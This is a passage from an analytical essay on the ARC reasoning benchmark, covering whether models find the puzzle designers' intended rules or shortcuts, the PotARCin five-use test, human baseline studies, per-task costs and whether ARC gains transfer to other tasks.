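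With digits and no Python, o3 solved 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. The comparable human figure, from the 2023 study, is 73%, which is lower than 91% because it counts only first attempts.

The researchers then compared the rules with those of the puzzles' designers. They called a rule intended if it used the designer's idea, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them. One person classified each rule and another reviewed it. In a separate check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 85% of the time on average.

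The table shows which rules came with the correct grids. The models worked from digits and could run Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

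About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is a minimum, because the graders could not classify nearly a fifth of the explanations. If all of those were based on an unintended or incorrect rule, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's, but that seems unlikely. Among the explanations the graders could classify, the share was 9%.

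Claude took a shortcut in a puzzle about a stack of overlapping shapes. It found the bottom shape by picking the colour with the lowest density, meaning the fewest cells for the size of its bounding box. o3 took another shortcut in a puzzle about above and below, choosing which cells to recolour by looking for the largest digit. Another puzzle had only two plausible outputs, so a rule that ignored the intended concept would be right about half the time.

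Some of the classifications are debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether empty cells connected to the edge of the grid. The graders called this rule unintended, although a programmer might well define "outside" that way.

The published percentages also show how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid. For o3, they correspond to these numbers of test inputs:

| Rule that o3 stated | Correct grid | Wrong grid |
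|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 |
| Not classified | 0 | 3 |

o3's output grid was correct 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Checking only the grid would therefore miss more than half of the cases in which o3 stated an unintended rule.

By the same arithmetic, Claude stated the intended rule for about 276 test inputs and o3 for about 275, even though Claude's grid score was about 20 points lower. Claude more often than o3 stated the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid, or returned it in a format that the scoring did not accept.

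Models also give different rules for the same puzzle from run to run. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, its rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only about 55% of the inputs. Across all its runs with digits, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test inputs. It evidently has most of the concepts these puzzles need but doesn't use them reliably.

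### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

These results matter less if models describe a different rule from the one they used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of the answers to puzzles written in digits. This check rules out descriptions unrelated to the answer, but it cannot separate two rules that give the same grid. For example, a model that solved the strip puzzle by taking the middle cell but described sorting would pass.

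Changing the puzzle's notation gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its rule. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" and gave the public evaluation tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted the model to the usual digits and that it may be using numerical shortcuts. That would explain the fall, but models may just read digits better than punctuation, since tables and code contain far more grids of digits. GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its correct answers there probably don't depend on the digits.

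The ConceptARC comparison shows that models can reach human scores in the standard format while relying on the intended ideas less often than people do. It doesn't show that people are better at avoiding shortcuts, because they saw coloured pictures and so couldn't use numerical ones. Nobody has tested whether people would use such shortcuts if they worked from digits.

### When the rule is better than the grid

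When tasks are presented as images, scores understate how often the models found the intended rule. Even with Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the test inputs but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude.

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Such visual errors appeared in about half of o3's answers and over three quarters of Gemini's. Python raised o3's score far above 5.6%, probably because o3 could measure the image with computer-vision software.

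Bober-Irizar's test with enlarged grids also suggested that a model can find a rule but fail to carry it out. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that models working from images cannot generalise within a task.

### Five uses of one rule

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than transform one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether the same is true of models. It adapts the idea from research on "Potemkin understanding", which examines whether models that can define a concept can also use it.

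The benchmark gives a model a puzzle's demonstrations and asks for five things, each in a separate conversation. For the blob-counting puzzle, they would be:

- Definition. The model writes a Python program that counts the blobs and draws the strip. The program must be right on the demonstrations, the original test input, about 250 stored examples and 50 new ones.
- Classification. The model sees five pairs of grids and decides whether each follows the rule. It fails if it misjudges any of the five.
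- Constrained generation. The model invents a new input and the correct strip for it.
- Editing. The model repairs a pair that breaks the rule, such as three blobs with a strip of four cells, without changing more than 70% of the cells in either grid.
- Inversion. The model receives a strip and draws an input that would produce it. For a strip of three 7s, three separate 7s on an empty grid would do.

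Classification uses several kinds of faulty pair. Some have the output of a different example, some come from a program with a step removed, and some are mistakes that people made when they tried the puzzle. The human mistakes were generally the hardest to spot. On the public training tasks, GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of these mistakes as correct and MiniMax M2.5 accepted 31%.

For each puzzle, the benchmark needs a generator, which makes new examples, and a verifier, which works out the correct output for any input. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides generators for all 400 public training tasks, and the examples they make stay close to the originals.

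In one puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. RE-ARC's generator also makes wider grids divided into three regions, which the demonstrations give a solver little reason to expect. When Beger and colleagues used RE-ARC's examples, the models' success at Definition fell to about 3%.

That figure is weak evidence about understanding, because solution programs written by people do badly on the same examples. Moffitt found that the human-written programs in Li and colleagues' collection succeeded on only 3.7% of RE-ARC's examples. Beger and colleagues were right to score the models on examples closer to the demonstrations.

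### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Five models each ran twice on the 400 public training tasks. On the standard test, which requires one output grid, they scored between 63% and 89%. Success on all five uses was 25 to 52 percentage points lower.

| Model | One output grid | All five uses | All five, if failures were independent | Weakest single use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 75.9% |
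| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 73.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 66.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 42.4% |

Any imperfect solver would show part of this drop. If a model succeeds at each use 84% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes all five only about 42% of the time (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42). The size of the drop alone is not evidence of shallow understanding.

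The last two columns are more informative. The independent figure is the product of a model's five success rates, which is how often it would pass all five uses of a rule if success at one were unrelated to success at another. At the other extreme, a model would succeed at every use whenever it found the rule and fail at every use otherwise. Its failures would then occur on the same puzzles, so it would pass all five about as often as it passed the use with its lowest success rate.

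Every model falls between these extremes. Gemini is about halfway, and the other four are closer to the independent figure. A model that succeeds at one use of a rule is clearly more likely to succeed at the others, partly because easy puzzles are easy in every form. How well a model can use a rule seems to depend a good deal on the form of the question.

The models also rank differently when they must pass all five uses. Kimi had the lowest score on the standard test but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax, and about as often as Claude. Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on the standard test, but their rates of passing all five uses differed by more than 20 points.

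Ordinary unreliability could explain many of the failures, since a model may fail when asked the same kind of question again. Beger and colleagues tested this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses, asking five more questions in two ways. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for each of the five uses once, compared with 20.2% when asked for a single use five times.

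They call this result the central practical argument for testing several uses. The advantage is real but small, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10.5 points, and it almost disappears when they leave out constrained generation (15.0% against 14.4%). Repetition alone would have revealed most of the failures in this experiment.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions for each of the 20 puzzles, and it failed at least one set on 15 of the puzzles. Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had just passed. Even so, a single pass was poor evidence that the model would pass every time.

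### Contradicting a correct program

A computer can also run a model's Definition program on the model's other answers to check whether they follow the same rule. Suppose a model writes a correct program for counting blobs, then produces an example that pairs three blobs with a strip of four cells. The program would output a strip of three, so the example does not follow the model's own rule.

Beger and colleagues looked at cases where the program was right on all the demonstrations and the original test input. On the public training tasks, the program agreed with another answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was also right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. They conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly.

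Most of that contrast follows from the definitions. A correct program can't match a wrong answer, so the 21.1% must come mainly from programs that pass the demonstrations and the test input but differ from the intended rule elsewhere. In those cases the model was consistent and had an unintended rule.

The rate of contradiction is a better measure. Based on the published counts, after writing a program that passed this check, the five models together contradicted it in about 12% of the examples they invented, about 6% of the inputs they worked out from an output, and about 7% of their individual classifications. These contradictions are not rare, but "frequently" is a little strong.

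The models also could not have detected them, because each question came in a new conversation. The input for the second question did not include the program the model had written for the first. The model may have inferred a different rule from the same demonstrations the second time, as the models in the ConceptARC experiment often did between runs.

### Fifty new puzzles

At least some of the models had an advantage on the public training tasks because they had trained on them. Beger and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, with their own generators and verifiers.

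Scores on the standard test were much lower, from 17% for Kimi to 64% for Claude. The models passed all five uses in 1% to 8% of evaluations. The independent figures were lower still, from almost zero to 1.6%. With 50 puzzles and two runs, 8% is eight successes out of 100. The intervals of the best and worst models overlap, so P-ARC can't reliably rank the models on all five uses.

Definition was the hardest use for every model. Claude produced the right output grid in 64% of evaluations but wrote a fully correct program in 25%. In at least 39% of evaluations, it answered the test input correctly but did not write a program that worked on further examples. Some of those programs may contain ordinary coding mistakes, although few crashed. Across the five models, most failures were programs that ran but returned a wrong grid.

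The drop in scores from the public tasks to P-ARC could have occurred because the puzzles were harder or because the models lacked practice with them, so it doesn't show how much the models had relied on familiarity. Beger and colleagues estimate that the new puzzles lie between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they did not measure this with outside participants. The drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 has the same two possible explanations.

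### Would people pass?

The argument behind PotARCin depends on the untested assumption that someone who has learned a rule can use it in all five ways. The team kept a P-ARC puzzle if at least one of the colleagues who tried it produced the correct output, which shows only that the standard version is solvable.

People might not do very well on all five uses either. Their average on ConceptARC, with three attempts, was 91%. If they succeeded at each use at that rate and their errors were independent, they would pass all five 62% of the time, which is close to Gemini's 58.2%. The 91% comes from different puzzles, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a score on five uses needs a human score for comparison.

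Low reasoning effort probably lowered the results too. The researchers mostly used low settings because the benchmark has so many questions. When they ran Claude without its usual reasoning budget, its success on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%.

The demonstrations can also fit more than one rule. In the blob puzzle, they don't settle how to treat cells that touch only at a corner, so if a classification question included such cells, one reasonable reading of the rule would be marked wrong. Using examples close to the demonstrations makes this less common, but Beger and colleagues accept that Classification measures agreement with the designer's rule and cannot prove that no other rule fits.

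Comparing the uses also needs care, because a Definition program has to work on about 300 examples, while an Inversion answer has to work only once, and models often chose the simplest input that worked. On P-ARC, a solver that called every pair faulty would score 16% on Classification. MiniMax scored 14% and Gemini 19%, so these results show almost no ability to tell good pairs from faulty ones.

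### How far does an inferred rule reach?

These limits weaken any claim that the models don't really understand ARC puzzles. The narrower finding that remains is that some rules generalise further than others within a task. The sorting rule generalises from the two demonstration strips to test A but not to test B. Claude's density rule works for all three test inputs of its puzzle but would fail on a slightly different stack. Either rule can earn the same leaderboard point as the intended one.

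Roughly a quarter of o3's points on ConceptARC came with a rule that was unintended or did not fit the demonstrations. That fraction may not hold for the much stronger models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Neither study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and puzzles that combine several ideas may leave less room for shortcuts. Leaderboard scores can't show whether a solver found the intended rule, because they contain no information about the rules.

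Adding more test inputs would be an easy improvement. Moffitt built his generators partly for a 2025 contest in which people wrote the shortest possible programs for ARC's training tasks. If entries had been tested only on the original examples, contestants could have stored the correct outputs in their programs, so he required every entry to pass hundreds of new examples per puzzle. The same generators could give a model 20 new inputs for each puzzle and show how often a model that solved the first input also solved the others.

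Extra inputs for the same puzzle would not reveal a rule like Claude's if the generator made only similar stacks. Detecting it requires a different puzzle about the same concept, an approach Moskvichev and colleagues proposed in 2023.

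## How much practice and computing did the scores take, compared with people?

A solver may find the intended rule because it reasons well or because it has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet's formula counts such practice against a system, so ranking two systems with equal ARC scores requires knowing how each was prepared.

Chollet wrote that in a fair comparison between a person and a machine, both must be able to learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge and aim for the same fixed level of skill, and whichever reaches that level with less experience is the more intelligent. He left computing out of the formula because he thought efficient use of information mattered more to research at the time, but he suggested that others might add terms for computing, time, energy or risk.

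When ARC Prize (2025) announced ARC-AGI-2, it began publishing the cost per task beside each score, arguing that cost is the easiest thing to compare directly between people and machines.

### What people score on ARC-AGI-1

For years, the human score usually cited for ARC came from two people who tried the 100 private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved all 100. ARC's makers have not said who the two were or how they were chosen, so the result shows what some people can do but is very weak evidence of how the average person would score.

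In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues measured typical human performance. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online piecework, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the public training set or the public evaluation set. On average, between ten and twelve people completed each of the 800 tasks. Everyone first solved one tutorial puzzle, then had three attempts per task. After each attempt, they learned only whether it was correct.

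| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group left before finishing. The average after three attempts would be 55.9% if every task they skipped were counted as failed, and 68.9% if every one were counted as solved. A third of the evaluation group solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

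(People often misquote these figures. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives 77% for the evaluation tasks, which is close to the training result. ARC Prize's announcement lists 64.2% beside models that had two attempts, though people needed three to reach it.)

LeGris and colleagues also compared people's mistakes with those of Greenblatt's system and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt. About 70% of people's wrong answers and about 90% of the models' had the right height and width. Roughly a tenth of people's wrong answers were copies of a grid in the puzzle, usually the test input, which may mean that the person had given up. Under 4% of the models' wrong answers were copies of a grid in the puzzle.

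A second attempt raised people's evaluation score by about a quarter, but the models' scores by only 7% to 9%. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison favours people, because they knew their first answer was wrong, whereas Greenblatt's system submitted the answers with the most votes. LeGris and colleagues are more careful about the averages, which they describe as what a paid internet worker will typically do at a given rate of pay.

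### How people can score both 100% and about half

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people, mostly in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

Several human scores from this study are in circulation, and they count different things:

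| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Final evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on the final tasks, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Success rate when all attempts at the final tasks are pooled, apparently |
| 62% | Success rate on all candidate test inputs, including rejected ones |
| 60% | ARC Prize's figure for the average participant |
| About 53% or less | Average on the semi-private tasks, inferred from a chart |

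The last figure comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*. Its author estimates that 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a typical semi-private task solved it. The higher averages probably include many of the easier public training tasks, so this estimate is the best available comparison for a model's semi-private score.

The 100% follows from how ARC Prize chose the tasks, because it discarded any that fewer than two people had solved. (Solving one of a task's several test inputs was enough.) Suppose nine people try a task and each has probability *p* of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

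$$1-(1-p)^9-9p(1-p)^8$$

When *p* is 0.53, a task has about a 99% chance of passing. A task that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance. A set of tasks that passed this test can therefore be very hard for the average person, and there is no record of anyone solving all 120 semi-private tasks.

Pooling results raises machine scores too. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, more than twice as many as the best single program. A fair machine counterpart to the human score of 100% would be the share of tasks that at least two of nine different systems can solve.

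The average may also understate what people could do with more patience. The study counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. According to the LessWrong post, a fixed session with a bonus for each success also rewards people for skipping hard puzzles.

### What people cost

ARC Prize put the human cost of ARC-AGI-2 at $17 per task. Most of that was a fee for showing up, and ARC Prize thought the minimum cost was probably between $2 and $5. H-ARC's participants received $10 for five tasks, with a possible $1 bonus, or about $2 per task and a little over $3 per evaluation task solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* estimates $0.30 to $0.60 per task, assuming one to two minutes of work at a median wage.

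One to two minutes per task seems too short. H-ARC's evaluation group spent almost six minutes per task, including the time they took to describe the rule in words. They spent about 1 minute 37 seconds per attempt thinking, if pauses of more than five seconds are a fair measure of thought. People took longer over these older puzzles than over ARC-AGI-2, even though the older ones are easier. H-ARC's participants had no time limit and were paid for completing five tasks, so they had less reason to hurry.

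The highest estimate of human cost is over 50 times the lowest, so the choice of estimate can change whether AI or people appear cheaper. The LessWrong post concludes that AI has become cheaper than people, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable results. They disagree largely because they use different estimates of human cost.

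### What the models cost

Prices for the leading models fell quickly between late 2024 and early 2026. These are ARC Prize's figures, most of them as collected in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*:

| When | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 | Unknown | Unknown |
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | Unknown | Unknown |
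| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Unknown | Unknown | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 96.0% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3's larger run at about 1/390 of the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes this mainly to fewer parallel samples and argues that the reasoning itself improved little. Cutting o3 from 1,024 samples to six made it about 170 times cheaper, which partly supports that explanation, but it also lowered o3's score by 12 points. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that smaller run at less than half the cost, so it was more efficient than o3, whatever the cause.

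The same happened on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Deep Think's score nearly doubled within months while its cost per task fell by more than 80%. By early 2026, several models cost less than the $17 per task that ARC Prize spent on people, and Opus 4.6 and the updated Deep Think also scored well above the estimated human average of 53%.

### What a price leaves out

A price per task includes a model's repeated attempts, long chains of reasoning and failed programs, so a developer can't hide a huge search behind a good score. But it measures what the customer pays, which depends on the seller's margins and discounts as well as on computing. ARC Prize's estimates for o3 changed tenfold although the runs stayed the same. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of models playing ARC-AGI-3's games, reports that using a model through its paid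 interface cost about five times the amount projected from subscription runs. Those runs had a different share of cached input, which is repeated text that the seller charges less for.

Contest prices leave out work done before an entry runs. Chollet and colleagues give NVARC's cost as $0.20 per task, which excludes generating its synthetic puzzles and training on them. That figure is roughly what the rules allow, since each entry had about $50 worth of computing for 240 tasks, or $0.21 each. (ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, which would be $0.42 each.)

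Training is also the largest cost left out for commercial models, and there is no obvious way to divide it among tasks. Suppose a company spent $10 million on practice with ARC-like puzzles. Spread over 120 test tasks, that would add about $83,000 to each. But if the practice also improved the model's answers to a billion other questions, spreading the cost over those as well would add only about a cent per question. The share that should count toward ARC therefore depends on whether the practice is useful outside it.

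Comparing energy use would avoid the problem of prices, but published comparisons are crude. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares a 20-watt brain working for two minutes, which uses 2,400 joules, with megawatt-scale computing, and estimates a gap of six or seven orders of magnitude. But a data centre's total power is hard to interpret without the number of tasks it handles at once. CompressARC's 20 minutes on a graphics card rated at 200 watts would use about 240,000 joules, or 100 times as much as the brain. These figures leave out any energy used to train a model or by a person's brain during childhood.

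### The systems side by side

The table lists practice and computing separately for examples of the main approaches. "Practice" means ARC-like puzzles other than the one being solved, except for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which trains on all its puzzles together.

| Solver | Score | Task set | Parameters | ARC-like practice | Computing or time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | 20.6% | ARC-AGI-1 private | None | None, but Wind studied public tasks | Up to about 10 million candidates |
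| CompressARC | 20% | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 76,000 | None | 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card |
| SOAR, smallest model, early round | 19.9% | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 7 billion | 400 puzzles, up to 20,000 examples | About 6,000 programs |
| TRM | 44.6% | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 7 million, without embeddings | 960 puzzles, about 1,000 versions of each | About 43 processor-minutes, including all training |
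| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | ARC-AGI-1 private | 8 billion | 400 rules, number of examples unknown | 51 seconds of training, plus search |
| Akyürek and colleagues, with Li and colleagues' models | 62.8% | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | Two models of 8 billion | 400,000 puzzles | Unknown for the whole system |
| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | Unknown | 300 puzzles, anything further unknown | 335,000 tokens |
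| NVARC | 24.03% | ARC-AGI-2 private | 4 billion in the main model | 103,000 puzzles, 3.2 million versions | Up to 12 processor-minutes |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% | ARC-AGI-2, presumably semi-private | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, price $13.62 |
| Average online worker, two attempts | 60.2% | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | Does not apply | One tutorial puzzle | About 6 minutes |

TRM's time per task is its three days of training on four processors, divided by the 400 evaluation tasks. NVARC's is the contest limit of 12 hours on four processors, divided by 240 tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also puts the number of NVARC's synthetic puzzles at 266,000, but 103,000 matches the team's own release.

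CompressARC and SOAR's smallest model solved almost the same share of the same 400 puzzles. CompressARC had trained on no other puzzle, while the SOAR model had practised on up to 20,000 examples that its own programs had made from the 400 training puzzles. CompressARC therefore ranks higher if practice on ARC is taken into account.

Chollet's definition also counts priors. The SOAR model had learned Python and much else before it saw a puzzle, which should widen CompressARC's lead. But Liao and Gu built ideas about direction and symmetry into CompressARC's layers, and for a puzzle about extending lines, those layers may supply more of the solution than the SOAR model's knowledge of code. The two systems also probably solve different puzzles, since CompressARC can't count, and one set may require more generalisation than the other. CompressARC clearly ranks higher when only practice is counted,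 but nobody has the numbers needed to rank the two systems by the whole formula.

### Why nobody can rank the commercial models

The table has the most gaps for the systems with the highest scores. Companies don't disclose their training data, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, many of the reported parameter counts are estimates by outsiders.

To estimate the priors behind Gemini's score, a researcher would have to know which parts of its training bear on ARC and how much each contributes. Even the total amount of training data would not be enough, because Chollet's measure of priors counts only information that helps with the task. Training on every medical journal would barely lower a model's ratio, while training on a few thousand ARC-like puzzles might lower it a great deal.

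Counting practice puzzles wouldn't give the experience term either, because Chollet counts only information that is relevant and new to the system when it arrives. Once a network has learned that recolouring a puzzle leaves its rule unchanged, another recoloured copy teaches it almost nothing. NVARC's 3.2 million examples therefore contain much less experience than the number suggests. The size of the difference depends on how quickly the model learned, since a slow learner gets new information from many more of the repetitions.

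ARC-AGI-3 directly measures one part of experience, the actions a system takes during a game. For each level the system completes, the score compares its number of actions with a human baseline. The people in *ARC-AGI-3*'s own study had one attempt at each game and were asked to stop after about 20 minutes. Counting actions works equally well for people and machines and needs no information from the developer. But the count excludes practice before the game, so a model's score would not be lowered if it had practised on a million similar games.

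### Does a lifetime of seeing make the comparison unfair?

With two attempts each, the average online worker solved 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks and Akyürek and colleagues' combined system solved 62.8%, too close to say which did better. The worker had practised on one tutorial puzzle and the system on 400,000 synthetic ones, so by this count the worker learned from far fewer examples.

But the worker also brought decades of visual experience. H-ARC's participants were about 40 years old on average, and a person of that age has spent over 200,000 waking hours among objects, containers, patterns and screens. In Chollet's formula, any of this experience that helps with ARC counts among the priors and would lower the person's ratio.

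Chollet's answer is that ARC requires only core knowledge, which he and his colleagues say children typically acquire before the age of four. If that is right, most of an adult's experience is irrelevant to the tasks, and the formula doesn't count it. Results from the ARC-AGI-2 study fit this view, because none of the background factors participants reported, including experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles, was clearly related to their performance. But the study couldn't detect the effect of experience that all its participants shared. Almost every adult has spent years looking at maps, icons and grids, and testing young children would be a better way to find out how much that helps.

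Which side the comparison favours depends on the machine. People's visual experience gives them an advantage over a network that starts from random weights, such as CompressARC, which lacks most of what a four-year-old knows about objects. Chollet writes in his guidelines that a system with fewer priors than the test assumes is at a disadvantage.

Comparing people with a commercial model on scores alone probably favours the model. It was trained on far more text than anyone could read, including descriptions of objects and shapes, and very likely on ARC puzzles and their solutions. People have the advantage of seeing a grid as a picture instead of a string of digits, but that doesn't offset the model's practice, because a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle would have the same disadvantage.

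## Do gains on ARC carry over to other kinds of task?

People look at ARC scores mainly to learn how a system might cope with other unfamiliar problems. A company that pays to train a model on ARC also gets more for its money if the model improves at mathematics or programming too.

Arguments about whether gains on ARC carry over often mix up three claims, any of which can be true without the other two. The first is that learning from other tasks helps with ARC, and the second is that learning on ARC helps with other tasks. The third is that models with high ARC scores tend to do well on other tests, which could be true simply because newer models are better at most things.

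### From videos to grids

It is hard to test whether language models apply what they learned elsewhere to ARC, because their training data probably includes text about the puzzles. Video-generation models allow a cleaner test. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025), an early attempt to use one on ARC, reports that the model's pretraining data included nothing resembling the benchmark, although this is hard to verify for a large collection of videos.

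Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, compared CogVideoX1.5, a five-billion-parameter video model, with a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. They turned each demonstration pair in a puzzle into a short video that shows the input grid for the first half and the output grid for the second. After training on these videos, the video model received the test input as an opening frame and generated the rest. Its last frame was its answer. The language model received the same grids as text and answered in text.

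To keep the rest of the comparison as even as they could, the researchers gave both models the same demonstrations, froze the original weights and trained only small adapters in corresponding layers. The video model's adapters were somewhat larger, but they found that changing adapter size made little difference.

With two attempts per test input, the video model solved 16.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and the language model 8.00%, a gap of nearly four standard errors if they used all 400 public evaluation tasks. They also compared the two models on other puzzles:

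| Test | Training examples | Video model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Each puzzle's demonstrations | 16.75% | 8.00% |
| ConceptARC, three attempts | Each puzzle's demonstrations | 33% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 1,000 | 79% | 14% |
| Mazes | 300 | 100% | 11.5% |
| Mazes larger than those in training | 300 | 75.5% | 2% |
| Chess, checkmate in one move | 1,000 | 22% | 56% |

Chess is the exception, probably because the language model's training data included a lot of it. The advantage seems to depend on how closely the pretraining matches the task, and ARC is closer to video than to most text.

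However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on video. Acuaviva and colleagues report no run of the same video network with random weights, which would show how well it does without pretraining. The two models also differ in architecture, and one works with pictures while the other works with text. In Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests, VARC, the image network that started from random weights, solved 35.5% of the public evaluation tasks with per-task training alone, more than twice the video model's score. This shows that a suitable network using a picture format can do well without video pretraining, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from that pretraining, because VARC's designers had adapted it to ARC.

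Acuaviva and colleagues trained a small Gemma model, which accepts both text and images, on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 6% of new puzzles presented as text and none presented as images, so presenting a puzzle as an image helps only if the model can read the image.

Pretraining on video did not guarantee a high score either. On ConceptARC, the 13-billion-parameter video model LTX scored 24%, the same as a language model less than a third of its size, while another video model, Wan2.1, scored 41%. The researchers suspect that LTX loses detail because it compresses its frames so strongly. The video models' advantage was largest on counting, where CogVideoX1.5 scored 57%, Wan2.1 83% and the language model 13%. Watching objects move could plausibly teach a model to treat blobs as separate things. But writing a grid out as text also makes blobs harder to pick out, so some of the advantage may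 not come from video pretraining.

### From ARC to mathematics and code

Experiments in 2024 and 2025 that trained models on ARC mostly measured the effect on ARC itself or on puzzles in the same format. The Tiny Recursive Model also learned Sudoku, but it used a separate network for each kind of puzzle, so nothing learned from one kind could carry over to another.

Cole and Osman think ARC practice teaches general habits, such as checking a guess against every demonstration. These habits would also help a programmer looking for a bug. If Cole and Osman are right, a model that practices on ARC should get better at other problems in which it has to infer a rule from examples, even when there are no grids.

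ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models do well only where the underlying model knows the subject thoroughly and developers can check answers exactly. On this view, a model that practises on ARC learns chains of reasoning specific to ARC and would need separate practice for a different subject. The paper claims that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by their knowledge of a subject. That seems too strong, since a mechanic reasons better about an engine than about a tax return, but people do seem to need less preparation for a new subject than models do.

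Researchers could test these views by training one copy of a model on ARC puzzles and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then comparing the two on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. The second copy is needed because almost any extra training might improve a model's answers, for example by making it follow the required format more reliably.

A small benefit would be easy to miss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that practice raises a model's ARC score by 20 points and its mathematics score from 40% to 42%. If each copy answers 500 mathematics questions, the standard error of the difference is about

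$$\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{500}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3 points, so the gain would be indistinguishable from chance. It would take about 4,800 questions to make a 2-point gain twice as large as its standard error. (Giving both copies the same questions would reduce the number somewhat.) A study that found no benefit on a few hundred questions would therefore leave open a gain one tenth as large as the gain on ARC.

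### Do the same models do well on everything?

ARC Prize relies heavily on timing to argue that its benchmark measures something broader. *ARC-AGI-3* says ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and treats the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores as a sign of the abilities that made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex useful. According to Faisal, ARC Prize also connects the new mathematical proofs of 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, because it thinks both require setting goals, planning, memory and exploration.

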